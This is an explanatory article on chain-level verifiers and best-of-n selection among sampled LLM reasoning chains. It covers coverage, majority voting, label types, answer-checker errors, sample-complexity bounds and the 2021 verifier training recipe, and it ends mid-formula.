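# Chain-level verifiers and best-of-n selection among sampled reasoning chains

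## Reasoning chains, sampling and the choice among several answers

A language model can answer the same problem many times, and its answers often differ. A chain-level verifier is a second model that takes the problem and one complete written solution and scores the solution's correctness. It is called "chain-level" because it is trained on one correct-or-incorrect label per solution, without labels for the separate steps. In best-of-n selection, the first model generates n solutions, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

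Best-of-n selection is a form of parallel test-time scaling. Test-time scaling means spending more computation when a model answers a question, without changing the model. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes parallel scaling, where a model produces several independent outputs and some mechanism picks one, from sequential scaling, where each step builds on the one before it.

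### How a model writes a chain

A reasoning chain, or chain, is the full text a model writes for one problem, from first step to final answer. The model that writes it is the generator. Xiao and Zhu (2026) give an example in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. John is twice as old as Mary, and Mary will be 10 in three years. How old is John? A model that answers at once may output 20, because "twice" and "10" appear close together in the question. A model that writes out the steps gets 10 − 3 = 7 for Mary and 2 × 7 = 14 for John. Writing out the steps can greatly improve accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) report that a model with six billion parameters solved 5.2% of grade-school word problems when trained to give only the final answer, and 20.6% when it wrote a full solution first.

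Generators produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the user or developer chooses. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next position.

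Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so by convention the system takes the most likely token every time, which is also the formula's limit as T approaches 0. This method, called greedy decoding, in principle yields the same chain on every run, so there is nothing to choose among. Cobbe and colleagues used T = 0 when their model had one guess and T = 0.7 when it had a hundred, because they found by trial that these values worked best.

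*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem that shows how reasoning chains can diverge. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, one after 20 miles and one 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The greedy chain from Google's PaLM-540B model answered 60 − 20 = 40. One sampled chain computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. The arithmetic in the greedy chain and the first sampled chain is identical up to "60 − 20", where the greedy chain continues with an equals sign and the sampled chain with a minus sign.

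Each token becomes part of the input for every later token, so an early mistake tends to affect the rest of the chain. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their models had no mechanism for correcting their own errors. Xiao and Zhu describe how reinforcement learning has since produced models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, that re-check steps and repair mistakes within a chain. This training rewards a model for chains that end in the right answer. Sampling from these models is still random, so repeated attempts at a hard problem can produce different answers.

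### Single-sample accuracy and coverage

Single-sample accuracy, p, is the probability that one chain sampled for a given problem at fixed settings is correct. In mathematics experiments, a chain usually counts as correct if its final answer matches a reference answer.

Coverage is the probability that at least one of n sampled chains is correct; the literature also calls it pass@n. If the chains are independent, all n of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and therefore

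coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a generator has a probability p = 0.3 of producing a correct chain for a problem, the probability that at least one sampled chain is correct (the coverage) is 0.30 with one chain, 0.83 with five and 0.9992 with twenty.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives the coverage for a single problem. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that if p is the average accuracy over a benchmark of mixed difficulty, the formula gives only an upper bound. Suppose each sample has a 0.6 chance of solving any problem in one half of the benchmark and no chance of solving any in the other half. The average accuracy is 0.3, as before, but coverage at n = 20 is 0.50, and more samples cannot raise it above that.

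Coverage has to be estimated, because nobody knows p exactly. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard estimator that counts subsets. Suppose a generator writes ten chains for a problem and three are correct. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten chains, and 21 of them contain no correct chain, so the estimate of coverage at n = 5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Putting p = 3/10 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives 0.83, and this method underestimates coverage on average.

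### The benchmarks

Four sets of problems recur in this literature.

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.
- MATH, also from 2021, contains 12,500 harder problems from secondary-school competitions; many studies use a 500-problem subset called MATH-500.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest whose papers have 15 problems each, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.
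- MMLU-Pro contains about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, most with ten options, so that a blind guess is right roughly one time in ten.

GSM8K and MATH are now largely solved. In 2021 OpenAI reported that its verifier-based system scored 55% on GSM8K problems, slightly below the 60% scored by a small sample of children aged 9 to 12. *Benchmark Health Index*, a 2026 assessment of 158 benchmarks, calls GSM8K a "saturated legacy benchmark". *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists MATH-500 among the older benchmarks that the strongest models have nearly exhausted, and found no MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half no longer reliably tell the top models apart.

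Both sets remain useful as test beds because their answers are known and a weaker generator still gets many of the problems wrong, so the choice among chains matters. When p is close to 1, almost any way of choosing works.

### Generation and selection

To return a correct answer, a system must generate at least one correct chain, and its selection rule must then pick a correct chain from the pool. Coverage measures only the first step. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) defines conditional selection accuracy as the probability that the selection rule picks a correct chain when the pool contains at least one. The accuracy of the returned answer is the product of coverage and conditional selection accuracy.

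The gap between coverage and returned accuracy can be very wide. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 chains for each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 chains to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in returned accuracy from any of their selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Conditional selection accuracy, which is returned accuracy divided by coverage, therefore fell from about 49% to about 42%. The problems that only a huge pool could cover had very few correct chains among thousands of wrong ones, and the selection methods mostly failed to pick the correct ones.

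Some tasks have an automatic checker, which makes selection easy. The proof assistant Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a test suite can run a candidate program. However, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on a system for programming contests, reports that earlier code benchmarks commonly marked incorrect programs as correct because they had too few tests. An ordinary word problem has no checker when the model is in use. Researchers measure coverage with reference answers, which exist only because someone solved the benchmark problems beforehand.

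### Majority voting

The simplest selection rule needs no second model. Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues introduced under the name self-consistency, extracts the final answer aᵢ from each chain and returns the most frequent one:

â = argmax over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 when chain i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. The rule is based on the idea that sound chains reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistaken chains tend to go wrong in different ways. In the bike problem, the two sampled chains that reach 25 by different routes outvote the single chain that reaches 40. By sampling 40 chains per problem, Wang and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

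This is a plurality vote, so the correct answer need not come up more than half the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can succeed even at p = 0.3 if the wrong answers are spread out. If seven different wrong answers each come up with probability 0.1, the correct one wins once the pool is large enough. But if a single tempting mistake, such as forgetting Henry's second stop, accounts for 0.4 of the samples, the vote favors that mistake, and more samples make the wrong result more certain. Bay and Yearick show that the vote converges on the generator's most common answer, so its accuracy levels off at the share of problems where that answer is correct, and can decline on the way there. The guide's claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of chains is therefore too strong.

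Voting also requires answers that a program can compare for equality, such as numbers or option letters. Counting identical proofs would be pointless, because two proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence.

### Verifiers and best-of-n

Voting uses only the last line of each chain. One way to use more of the text is to keep the chain to which the generator assigned the highest probability. Wang and colleagues tested this on a GPT-3 model and gained much less than from voting. They saw a likely reason in PaLM-540B, which, after adjustment for length, assigned nearly the same probability to all its chains for a problem, right or wrong. They thought this explained why earlier researchers had trained a separate model to judge solutions.

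That separate model is the verifier. It takes a problem x and a chain y and returns a score v(x, y). Best-of-n samples chains y₁ to yₙ and returns

ŷ = argmax over y in {y₁, …, yₙ} of v(x, y)

Suppose five chains for the bike problem end in 40, 40, 40, 25 and 25, and a verifier gives them scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.60. Majority voting returns 40. Best-of-n returns the fourth chain and its answer, 25. Now change one number and let the second chain score 0.95. Best-of-n returns 40, even though the verifier was right about the other four chains. Because the rule looks only at the top of the ranking, one badly overrated chain is enough to spoil the result. (Rules that add up the scores behind each answer soften this.)

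Coverage is the highest accuracy any verifier can achieve, since the system can only return a chain that is in the pool. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, best-of-n would pick a chain at random, and its accuracy would be p. Most practical verifiers achieve an accuracy between p and coverage.

Verifiers can be expected to help because checking a solution is often simpler than producing one, as OpenAI argued in 2021. School arithmetic fits that description well enough, but Venktesh V and colleagues note that some tasks are easy to solve and hard to verify. They treat the relative difficulty of solving and verifying as something that varies by task and affects which kind of verifier is suitable.

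### From reranking to verifiers

Choosing among candidate outputs is much older than large language models. Speech recognisers, syntactic parsers and machine translation systems of the 1990s and 2000s commonly produced a list of their n best candidates. A second model then reordered the list, a step known as reranking, using features that took too much computation or were too global for the first model. Majority voting has a precursor from the same period in minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the output with the lowest expected error over the distribution of possible outputs. Xiao and Zhu trace this method to a 2004 paper by Kumar and Byrne. If the error is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one, the best choice is the most probable answer, and a vote among samples estimates which answer that is.

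With neural language models, the candidates came from random sampling. A chatbot project in 2020 ranked sampled replies by the model's own probability. In the same year, Nichols and colleagues trained a ranker for collaborative storytelling on human workers' preferences. In 2021, two groups working at the same time applied the idea to math word problems. Shen and colleagues trained one model both to generate solutions and to rank them, writing the solutions as mathematical expressions. Cobbe and colleagues used solutions in ordinary language and kept the generator and the verifier as separate networks so that the generator would not overfit. They trained the verifier only on whether each sampled chain had reached the correct final answer.

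## Labels for whole chains: what they say and what they cost

Cobbe and colleagues gave each chain an answer-match label, which is positive if the chain's final answer equals the reference answer and negative otherwise. The alternative is a chain-validity label, which is positive only if the reasoning is sound throughout. A verifier learns to predict the labels it is trained on, so the choice of label determines whether a high score means that the answer is probably right or that the reasoning is probably sound.

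### Where the two labels disagree

In the bike problem, the correct steps are 60 − 15 = 45 and 45 − 20 = 25. Suppose a chain instead computes 60 − 15 = 55 and then 55 − 20 = 25. Each subtraction is off by ten, and the errors cancel. The answer-match label is positive and the chain-validity label is negative.

A lucky guess has the same effect, and is more likely when there are fewer possible answers. Suppose a generator can work out 40% of a set of questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If the questions are yes/no, half the guesses succeed, and 30 of every 70 positive answer-match labels come from guesses. If there are ten options, as in most MMLU-Pro questions, 6 of every 46 do. An AIME problem has a thousand possible answers, so blind guesses almost never succeed.

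Chains that contain a correction are harder to classify. A generator may write 60 − 20 = 40, add that this ignores the second stop, and go on to 45 − 20 = 25. The answer-match label is positive. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, count a chain as correct only if every step is correct. This chain fails by that rule, although a teacher would probably give it full marks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, report that one current reasoning model, QwQ-32B, frequently produces self-reflective passages. Anyone who collects chain-validity labels for such models has to decide whether a withdrawn step counts.

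Sound reasoning can also get a negative answer-match label. The answer key may be wrong, or the program that reads the chain may extract the wrong number or treat "25 miles" and "25" as different answers. A chain that derives 25 but writes 52 on its last line is a borderline case. Li and colleagues told their annotators to mark such responses wrong, which makes sense if the user will see only the final answer.

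A verifier's score can be right under one label and wrong under the other. Cobbe and colleagues show a chain with the right answer but a faulty explanation, which their verifier scored low. The low score is an error under the answer-match label, but they considered it correct because the explanation was wrong. They picked the example by hand, so it shows only that a verifier trained on answer-match labels can sometimes detect bad reasoning.

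### Human labels for sound reasoning

Jacovi and colleagues had people judge whether reasoning chains were valid, to test automatic verifiers. Their dataset, REVEAL, uses questions that need several facts or a rough estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three language models (Flan-PaLM-540B, GPT-3 and Flan-UL2-20B) generated the chains.

Annotators judged whether each step followed from the earlier ones, taking all stated facts as true. In a separate task, they compared each factual step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. A fully correct chain has to pass both tests. One example chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The conclusion follows from the figures, but the figure for Texas is wrong.

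Thirteen annotators did most of the work, after three pilot rounds of selection and training, and five of them judged each item. Jacovi and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.49 for factual support and 0.46 for logic, so the annotators disagreed about half as often as they would have by chance. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8.

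Jacovi and colleagues treated a whole chain as contested if fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label for any one of its steps. They set aside 224 contested chains, 18% of the total, which left 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps. Of the remaining chains, 200 were fully correct.

These figures suggest that chain-validity labels take a lot of work to collect. With five annotators on each of two tasks, the 1,226 chains required roughly 12,000 annotation passes, or about 60 for every fully correct chain in the final set. Using one annotator per chain would reduce the work, but with agreement this low, many labels would depend on which annotator assigned them.

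Longer chains would be more likely to contain a contested step. About 250 of the roughly 4,200 steps in the full collection, or 6%, were contested. If contested steps occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one would be 71% in a 20-step chain and 95% in a 50-step chain. REVEAL's chains averaged between three and four steps, while the QwQ-32B responses in VerifyBench average 4,553 tokens.

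Some of the difficulty is specific to REVEAL. Of its 1,002 chains, 77.3% contained a step that the retrieved paragraphs did not fully support, while only 18.5% contained a logical error. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that only 19 were false; for most of the others, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs or the annotator needed background knowledge. The figure of 200 therefore understates the number of sound chains. Mathematics depends less on looking up facts, but annotators' agreement was no higher on logic than on facts, and calculations and units were the most common problem in the contested logical steps (42%). Jacovi and colleagues think that clearer instructions and annotators with subject knowledge would remove some of the disagreement.

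### What answer-match labels cost

Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 chains for each of 7,500 training problems, which gave them 750,000 labelled chains without anyone having to read them. Once a problem has a reference answer, each further label takes only the computation to generate a chain and compare its answer with the reference.

The human work is in writing the problems and checking their reference answers. For GSM8K, contractors wrote the problems and other contractors re-solved each one. The team repaired or discarded any problem on which the answers differed. In a second check on a smaller subset, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. A bad reference answer affects every chain for its problem, so sampling more chains per problem would only add more wrong labels. If the 1.7% rate held for the whole training set, the faults would affect about 130 problems and 13,000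 chains.

People also find it much easier to agree on whether an answer matches the reference answer. In VerifyBench, specialists compared model responses with reference answers for 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Their agreement was between 0.88 and 0.92. The gap with REVEAL is large, although the comparison is loose because VerifyBench does not specify its measure of agreement and its annotators discussed disputed cases.

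Many tasks have no reference answer to match. A proof ends with the statement to be proved, so every attempted proof would "match". A request for advice may have several good answers. In open research, nobody knows the answer yet. REVEAL's estimation questions have no clear reference answers. For such tasks, a chain-level label has to come from a judgment of the content or, for formal proofs, from a proof checker such as Lean.

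### Errors in answer checkers

An answer checker is a program that finds the final answer in a chain and compares it with the reference answer. Many papers also call it a verifier, but unlike a chain-level verifier, it has access to the reference answer.

Most answer checkers use fixed rules to compare text, numbers or algebraic expressions, and they usually err by rejecting right answers. *TinyV* (2025) lists differences from the reference answer that can cause this, such as extra spaces in "f(x) = 2 x" or ∞ in place of +∞. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers in mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99, so almost everything they accept is right. Their average recall, the share of right answers they accept, is 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics but only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. The recall figures come from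 *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which treated GPT-4o's judgments as correct.

Much of the drop outside mathematics comes from the form of the answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) used 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them, while a language model trained as a checker accepted 78.7%. Lists and free text caused the most rejections, and the trained checker helped most in fields like physics and engineering.

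Small choices in the checking software also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that parsing the reference answer directly could alter the expression, and that wrapping the answer in the LaTeX "boxed" command, which marks final answers, avoided this.

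When a checker rejects right answers, correct chains end up among a verifier's negative examples. Suppose 30 of 100 chains are correct and the checker never accepts a wrong one. If its recall is 0.9, 3 of the 73 negative examples are correct, or 4%. If its recall is 0.4, 18 of 88 are, or 20%. The share was even higher, 38.5%, in an audit of 226,000 rejected responses that Gupta and Joshi cite.

Such errors depend on notation and format and tend to affect several chains for the same problem together, so they don't average out like random noise. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 among eight responses to one problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. A verifier trained on these labels could learn to give low scores to unusual notation.

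Using a language model as the checker reduces the dependence on format, but it often accepts wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Models differ in which errors they make. In one VerifyBench setting, the specialized checker xVerify-9B-C accepted only 54% of correct mathematics answers, against 92% for the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The specialized checker was still more accurate overall, at 83% against 78%, because it accepted fewer wrong answers.

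### How many labelled chains are enough

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study this question using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, which is used to calculate how many examples are enough for a given error rate. They start with a set H of candidate verifiers. Each candidate outputs yes or no for each step of a chain in turn, and accepts the chain if every output is yes.

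Their basic result rests on three assumptions:

- One of the candidates is perfect.
- The training chains are independent draws from some distribution, and new chains come from the same distribution.
- Each training label either marks the chain as correct or gives the position of its first faulty step.

The learner chooses any candidate that agrees with all the training labels. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

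m = (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

labelled chains, where |H| is the number of candidates. The proof is short. A candidate with an error rate of ε or more agrees with one random label with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no larger than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the probability that any of them passes all m tests is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

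With a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 369 chains. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 14. If H is infinite, ln|H| is replaced by the VC dimension of H (a measure of its complexity) multiplied by the logarithm of the maximum chain length.

If the labels mark chains only as correct or incorrect, the same argument, with the same m, limits the rate of wrong verdicts on whole chains. It doesn't guarantee that the verifier will find the first faulty step.

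Answer-match labels fit the first assumption poorly, because lucky guesses and checker errors would make even a perfect judge of reasoning disagree with some of them. Balcan and colleagues also analyze the case with no perfect candidate, where the number of chains grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the example above, their proof gives about 15,300 chains instead of 369. The guarantee is also weaker, because the chosen verifier only comes within ε of the candidate that best predicts the labels, including any that reward lucky guesses.

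The second assumption fails when the generator responds to the verifier, for example by rewriting a rejected step, because its new chains no longer come from the training distribution. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal. On most problems, the verifier must accept no faulty chain, wherever the chain comes from.

The amount of data needed for this goal depends on how many correct chains each problem has. The formula above still holds, with m counting problems instead of chains, if each problem has only a few correct chains, the training data include all of them, and the set of possible steps is finite. Nobody has to label faulty chains in this case, because any departure from the listed chains serves as a negative example. But if a problem has many correct chains and the learner sees only one of them, chosen at random, for each training problem, the number of examples needed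 can grow in proportion to |H| itself.

To see why, imagine one problem whose possible chains fall into a million equal groups. Each candidate rejects one group and accepts the rest. A correct chain from group 7 rules out only the candidate that rejects group 7. After 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups are still unseen, and any of them could be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts even half of the correct chains must accept about 250,000 of these unseen groups, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting the faulty group. Some sets of candidates avoid this problem. For example, if each candidate allows a different subset of n possible axioms, there are 2ⁿ candidates, but a number of examples proportional to n is enough.

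Allowing a few wrong acceptances also greatly reduces the number of mistakes in the worst case. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed distribution and lets chains arrive in any order, including in response to earlier verdicts. After each verdict, the learner finds out where the first faulty step is, if there is one. With a million candidate verifiers, a majority vote among those still consistent with the labels makes at most about 20 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a faulty step can be forced to reject sound steps 999,999 times. If it may accept one faulty chain, the worst case falls to on the order of a thousand mistakes.

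These results are more useful for comparing kinds of labels than for deciding how many chains to label. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. With the same ε, the basic formula gives a requirement of about 220 billion labelled chains, but Cobbe and colleagues trained useful verifiers on 750,000.

### Combining weak verifiers

Another way to save labels is to combine existing verifiers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) do this with Weaver, a system they describe in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. They used 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, some trained as reward models and others prompted to act as judges. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a plain average gives bad verifiers too much influence. A weighted combination fitted with all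 the correct labels beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but fitting the weights on only 1% of the labels lowered accuracy by 20.1% on average.

Weaver estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree with one another. A simplified case shows how this can work. Suppose half the chains are correct, and verifiers A, B and C are right with probabilities a, b and c, whether or not the chain is correct. If their errors are independent, A and B agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which can be rearranged as

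2 · P(A and B agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose that A and B agree on 74% of a set of unlabeled chains, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so a = 0.9, assuming that A is better than chance. The same method gives b = 0.8 and c = 0.6.

The real system allows different error rates on correct and incorrect chains. It also converts all scores to yes/no votes and discards the least informative verifiers. It still needs labels for about 1% of the data, typically five to ten questions, to estimate the share of chains that are correct.

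With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy across several reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 86.7% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report gains of 13.5% over majority voting and 17.1% over the plain average of verifier scores. Running 33 verifiers on every chain takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a single 400-million-parameter model to reproduce the combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%.

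Weaver's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make independent errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much independent information as two votes. If verifiers share a mistake, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Weaver also benefits from labels that other people paid for, since the reward models it uses were trained on labelled data.

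### Inverse reasoning models

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) builds a verifier from only problems and reference answers, with no human-written or human-checked chains. Unlike an ordinary generator, an inverse model receives an answer along with the problem and learns to predict the chain that led to that answer. To score a new chain, the system gives the inverse model the chain's own final answer and computes the average log-probability the model assigns to the chain's tokens. The idea is that a correct chain should be more predictable from its answer than an incorrect one.

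Training on correct chains alone did not work well, because the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, which is very short compared with the chain. Korman therefore sampled 32 chains per problem and added a second loss term for problems with both correct and incorrect chains:

loss = max(1 − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0)

Here ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average log-probabilities per token of the correct and incorrect chains. The loss is zero when ℓ₊ exceeds ℓ₋ by at least 1.

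Korman tested the method with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Korman sampled 32 chains per problem and compared methods only on problems with both right and wrong answers among the samples, since the choice of chain makes no difference on the others. On 3,483 such Countdown problems, majority voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, and the inverse model did so 3.1% of the time. Taking the shortest chain was wrong 13.1% of the time, so length alone accounts for much of the gain over voting.

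On GSM8K, the inverse model was right on 76.5% of 472 such problems and majority voting on 75.4%, a difference within the noise. The inverse model did better than voting when correct chains were in the minority (38.3% against 19.3%) but worse when they were in the majority (92.7% against 99.7%).

Korman suggests that the inverse model helps more on Countdown when it is used to write chains because a Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals much more about the solution than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem. The same reason may apply to scoring chains. But having the full expression also limits the practical value of the Countdown result, because a few lines of code can evaluate it and check it against the target. The method needs no labels for the reasoning itself, but it uses as many answer-match labels as an ordinary verifier, one for each sampled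 chain.

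## How a chain-level verifier is trained and tested

Once every chain has a label, a verifier learns to predict the labels through ordinary supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues described this procedure in 2021, using GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and later work treats their verifier as the standard baseline.

### The 2021 recipe

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model for two epochs on the GSM8K training problems and their human-written solutions. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) This model becomes the generator.
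2. Sample 100 chains per training problem from the generator at a temperature of 0.7, and give each chain an answer-match label.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, on the labelled chains for one epoch.

Cobbe and colleagues trained the generator for only two epochs to keep its chains varied. When they trained it for 100 epochs, its accuracy with a single guess rose almost throughout, but its coverage with 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Repeated training on the same problems made the model overconfident, so its 100 chains covered fewer of the possible solutions.

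The training solutions also contained calculator annotations. Whenever the generator wrote a calculation in the annotated form, a calculator filled in the result. This removed many arithmetic errors, so the verifier mostly had to detect whether a chain contained the right calculations.

### What the score estimates

The verifier is itself a language model. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one token of its vocabulary for scoring. The score is that token's logit, multiplied by one learned number and shifted by another, so the other logits remain free for predicting text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, describe the now usual version, in which a sigmoid function turns the logit z into a score between 0 and 1:

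s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A verifier of this kind is called discriminative. It outputs a score directly, in one pass over the chain, and writes no text.

Training adjusts the verifier's weights to reduce a loss computed from its score s and the chain's label y, which is 1 for a correct chain and 0 for an incorrect one. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared error, (s − y)². Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is −log s for a correct chain and −log(1 − s) for an incorrect one. Cobbe and colleagues tried both losses in their 2021 study and found a negligible difference.

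Under either loss, the best score is a probability. Suppose the verifier cannot distinguish between the chains in some group, and a share q of them have positive labels. If it gives them all the score s, the average squared error is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on s, so the loss is smallest when s = q. For cross-entropy, setting the derivative −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s) to zero gives the same answer. A well-trained verifier's score therefore estimates how often chains like this one have a positive label, which in this recipe means that the final answer matches.

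The estimate holds for the mix of chains in the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect chains, so a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a chain from such a mix is correct. If only 20% of the chains are correct when the system is in use, incorrect chains are four times as common as correct ones, and the odds fall to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. Correcting for the mix never changes the order of the scores, so best-of-n picks the same chain either way.

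### Which parts of the recipe matter

Cobbe and colleagues ran a series of ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see what it contributes.

By default, their verifier made a prediction after every token of the chain. This needs no extra labels, because the chain's single label serves as the target at every position. Partway through a chain, the best prediction is the share of the generator's continuations that end in the right answer. In the bike problem, if 30% of continuations from "60 − 20" end in the right answer, 25, and the rest end in wrong answers such as 40, the best prediction is 0.3. Reinforcement learning researchers call a function that makes such predictions a value function.

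A verifier can instead make a single prediction after the last token. The token-by-token verifier learned more slowly at first because predicting from part of a chain is harder and noisier. But it ended up more accurate, and it was still improving late in training, when the single-prediction verifier already showed signs of overfitting.

Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the single-prediction verifier was memorizing answers. Each training problem comes with 100 chains, so a verifier can reduce its loss by learning that chains for the bike problem are correct when they end in 25, which doesn't help on a new problem. Before the answer appears, the verifier can't use this shortcut and has to base its prediction on the reasoning so far.

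The dropout experiment supports this explanation. Dropout is a standard defense against overfitting that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, here 20%. It greatly improved the verifier with a single prediction, which then performed about as well as the token-by-token one. The token-by-token verifier gained only slightly from dropout. Much of the benefit of predicting after every token therefore seems to come from reduced overfitting. (GPT-3 had not used dropout in its original training, so the team first trained the models further with dropout switched on.)

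Two other choices helped the verifier model the generator's language. The first was to add a language-modelling objective, which improved the results. The verifier also learned to predict the text of the human-written solutions, with equal amounts of solution text and labelled chains in training. The second was to start the verifier from the generator's weights, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3 weights.

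Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, partly because a large generator writes more correct chains to begin with. But the verifier remained very useful even when it was much smaller than the generator, and they took this as a sign that it may often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

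With few training problems, the verifier did no better than a fine-tuned model that answers once. The suspected cause is again memorization, since a small set of answers is quicker to learn than the general signs of sound reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones to outperform the fine-tuned baseline. Sampling more chains per problem would not obviously fix this, because the correct answer to a problem is the same for every chain.

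### Learning from pairs of chains

Best-of-n only ever compares chains for the same problem, and a verifier can be trained on exactly that comparison. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, paired correct chains with incorrect chains for the same problem and used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that researchers developed for training chatbots on human preferences. The loss for a correct chain y₊ and an incorrect chain y₋ is

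loss = −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), with r(y) = β · log(V(y) / G(y))

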